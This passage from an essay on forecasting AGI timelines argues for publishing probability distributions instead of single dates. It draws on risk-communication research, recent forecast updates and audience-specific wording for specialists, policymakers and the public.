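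Ord replies that waiting won't help, because the uncertainty probably won't go away until AI is already transforming the world. By then, a government that has waited for a clear date will have only hasty, blunt measures left.

He is right about waiting, but "We don't know" is a poor way to say it. In the sea-level experiment, half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Stanford reports that this wiped out the benefit of giving the two extremes, and the share with high trust fell 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the single estimate. People seem to accept uncertainty better when it has limits. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites work in which many people attributed experts' uncertainty about the size of a risk to self-interest or incompetence. An AGI forecaster who says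 only "nobody knows" risks being suspected of both.

A very wide range might also sound like "nobody knows". Kerr and colleagues note that some research suggests people trust very large ranges less, while another study found that the width made no difference. A forecaster with an interval as wide as Ord's can avoid the problem by first giving the probability for a nearer date. Ord, for example, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five.

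A minister may also accept the range and pick whichever date suits them. Ord compares this minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor should have an evacuation plan for an early eruption and start building earthworks for a later one.

People do read ranges this way, but Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that participants did so less when the correct interpretation was clear. This favours attaching probabilities to dates. A minister can quietly choose 2050 from "between 2027 and 2050", but would have to explain ignoring "a 28% chance before the next president takes office".

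Single dates also let policymakers choose the forecast that suits them. A minister can quote Erdil's median of 2045 for the automation of remote work to support a late date, or Amodei to support an early one. Single dates from several experts offer as much choice as a range does, but without probabilities to discourage a bad choice.

### False precision

Specialists worry most about the objection that nobody has a model good enough to justify the numbers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters partly agree. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their earlier method, based on METR's task lengths, had "huge weaknesses". They couldn't say what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up, which could change the predictions enormously. After METR's November report surprised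 them, Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

Some researchers would abandon probabilities under "deep uncertainty", the IPCC's term for when experts can't agree on how a system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Experts disagree about all three for AGI. When the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, critics pressed its writers to say which were most likely. They refused, partly because societies react to what they expect, so a forecast can change the outcome. An AGI forecast could do this too, by persuading a government to slow AI down.

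Planners facing deep uncertainty look for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures and that they can adjust as they learn more. Seven American states have used such methods to manage the Colorado River, and the Dutch government uses them for flood defences. Similarly, CFG built a set of AI scenarios from 25 factors that could shape the technology's future, instead of forecasting one date.

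These methods are a good way to choose policies, but planners who use them still need probabilities. They have to decide which futures to include, and nobody can prepare equally for AGI in 2027 and in 2150. If no probabilities are published, readers will supply their own, as Taylor warned about the Bank of England's scenarios. A single date is no better, since it comes from the same weak models and readers can't tell from it how weak they are.

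The food authority's guidance calls a figure such as 30% a "precise" probability because it is a single number, but adds that nobody can know such a number with absolute precision. Assessors who don't want to commit to a single number can give an approximate probability, such as 20–40%. The drawback is that many studies find people prefer a known 30% chance of winning something to a vague 20–40% one. But Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic's results suggest that people judging forecasts don't necessarily share this preference.

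The lack of a good model is a reason to round the numbers rather than withhold them. Forecasters can defend "about one in four by 2029" but not a median given to the exact day.

### Can a wide forecast be wrong?

A forecaster who gives every year some probability can say afterwards that they allowed for whatever happened. This makes width look like a free way to avoid criticism, but in a fair comparison it has a price. Suppose two forecasters both have a median wait of five years from January 2026. One has the example's log standard deviation of 1, and the other has 2, which is much wider:

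| Outcome | Chance given by the narrower forecast | Chance given by the wider forecast | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives during 2026 | 5% | 21% | The wider, by 3.9 to 1 |
| AGI arrives during 2030 | 8.8% | 4.4% | The narrower, by 2 to 1 |
| No AGI by January 2046 | 8% | 24% | The wider, by 2.9 to 1 |

If AGI arrives in 2030, close to both medians, the forecaster with the wider distribution does worse, having given that year half as much probability as the other. People who heard only "2030" from each would think they had done equally well.

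The objection is stronger before AGI arrives, because a very wide forecast of its arrival rules out almost nothing in the next few years. Forecasters with wide distributions therefore have a particular need for near-term predictions that can be checked. The AI Futures Project could tell in November that its August distributions had been too slow only because it had put a probability on the pace of progress that month.

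### When the evidence points to next year

Ord wrote his essay eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. In the same newsletter, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) wrote that the report justified a "strong update" towards shorter timelines, and Lifland and colleagues used it to argue for an urgent pause in frontier AI development. If they are right, telling people in December 2026 that AGI could take until 2050 may sound complacent.

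Other observers haven't accepted the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolating METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times what AI handles in real work at OpenAI and 41 times what it handles at Google. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts points the other way, since nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. A reader who can't settle this disagreement has reason to keep a wide distribution, but with much more weight on the next two years than in March.

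The objection treats two pieces of advice as one. Strong enough evidence could make Ord's advice to *believe* a wide distribution out of date, but there would still be reason to *publish* the distribution, because a narrowing curve shows readers that the evidence has changed. In January Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. In November he and his colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Those two forecasts convey the new urgency better than the date "2027", which was already in the group's best-known title.

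Urgency also depends on the chance of an early arrival, not on the width of the whole forecast. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

### What to give each audience

The food authority divides its readers into technical, informed and entry-level audiences and writes in layers for them, sometimes within one news story, where the headline and opening suit everyone and the detail comes further down. The same approach works for AGI. The wording below uses the lognormal example:

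| Audience | What to lead with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | The full curve, with the milestone's definition, the conditions and earlier versions | A cumulative curve with downloadable data |
| Policymakers | Two or three dated probabilities | "30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 86% by the end of 2040" |
| General public | One sentence with an early and a late date around the median | "There are even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, but it could come as early as 2027 or as late as 2044" |

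Specialists need the full distribution because they will score it, combine it with other forecasts and look for mistakes. The objection that a distribution implies false precision matters most to them, so forecasters should also give them the reasoning and note where the model is weakest.

Forecasts for policymakers should give the probability of AGI by dates that match decisions they already face, such as an election or the year a law takes effect. This format is also the best way to guard against officials choosing a convenient year. Three probabilities are enough to show that the forecast is lopsided, and a minister can repeat them in a meeting.

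The sentence for the public follows the pattern of the sea-level experiment. Ord has suggested saying something similar in conversation, that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to say and gives two dates, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. In the same discussion, someone proposed giving three numbers, as American universities do for their students' test scores, and another person thought this would confuse over 90% of the people they knew. Nobody has tested whether people would understand three numbers in an AGI forecast.

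The food authority discourages ranges with no stated probability, because they have no defined meaning. The sentence written for the public therefore needs a second one where there is room: "There is a one-in-five chance that it falls outside those dates." The public sentence, the dated probabilities and the curve should all include the month the forecast was made.
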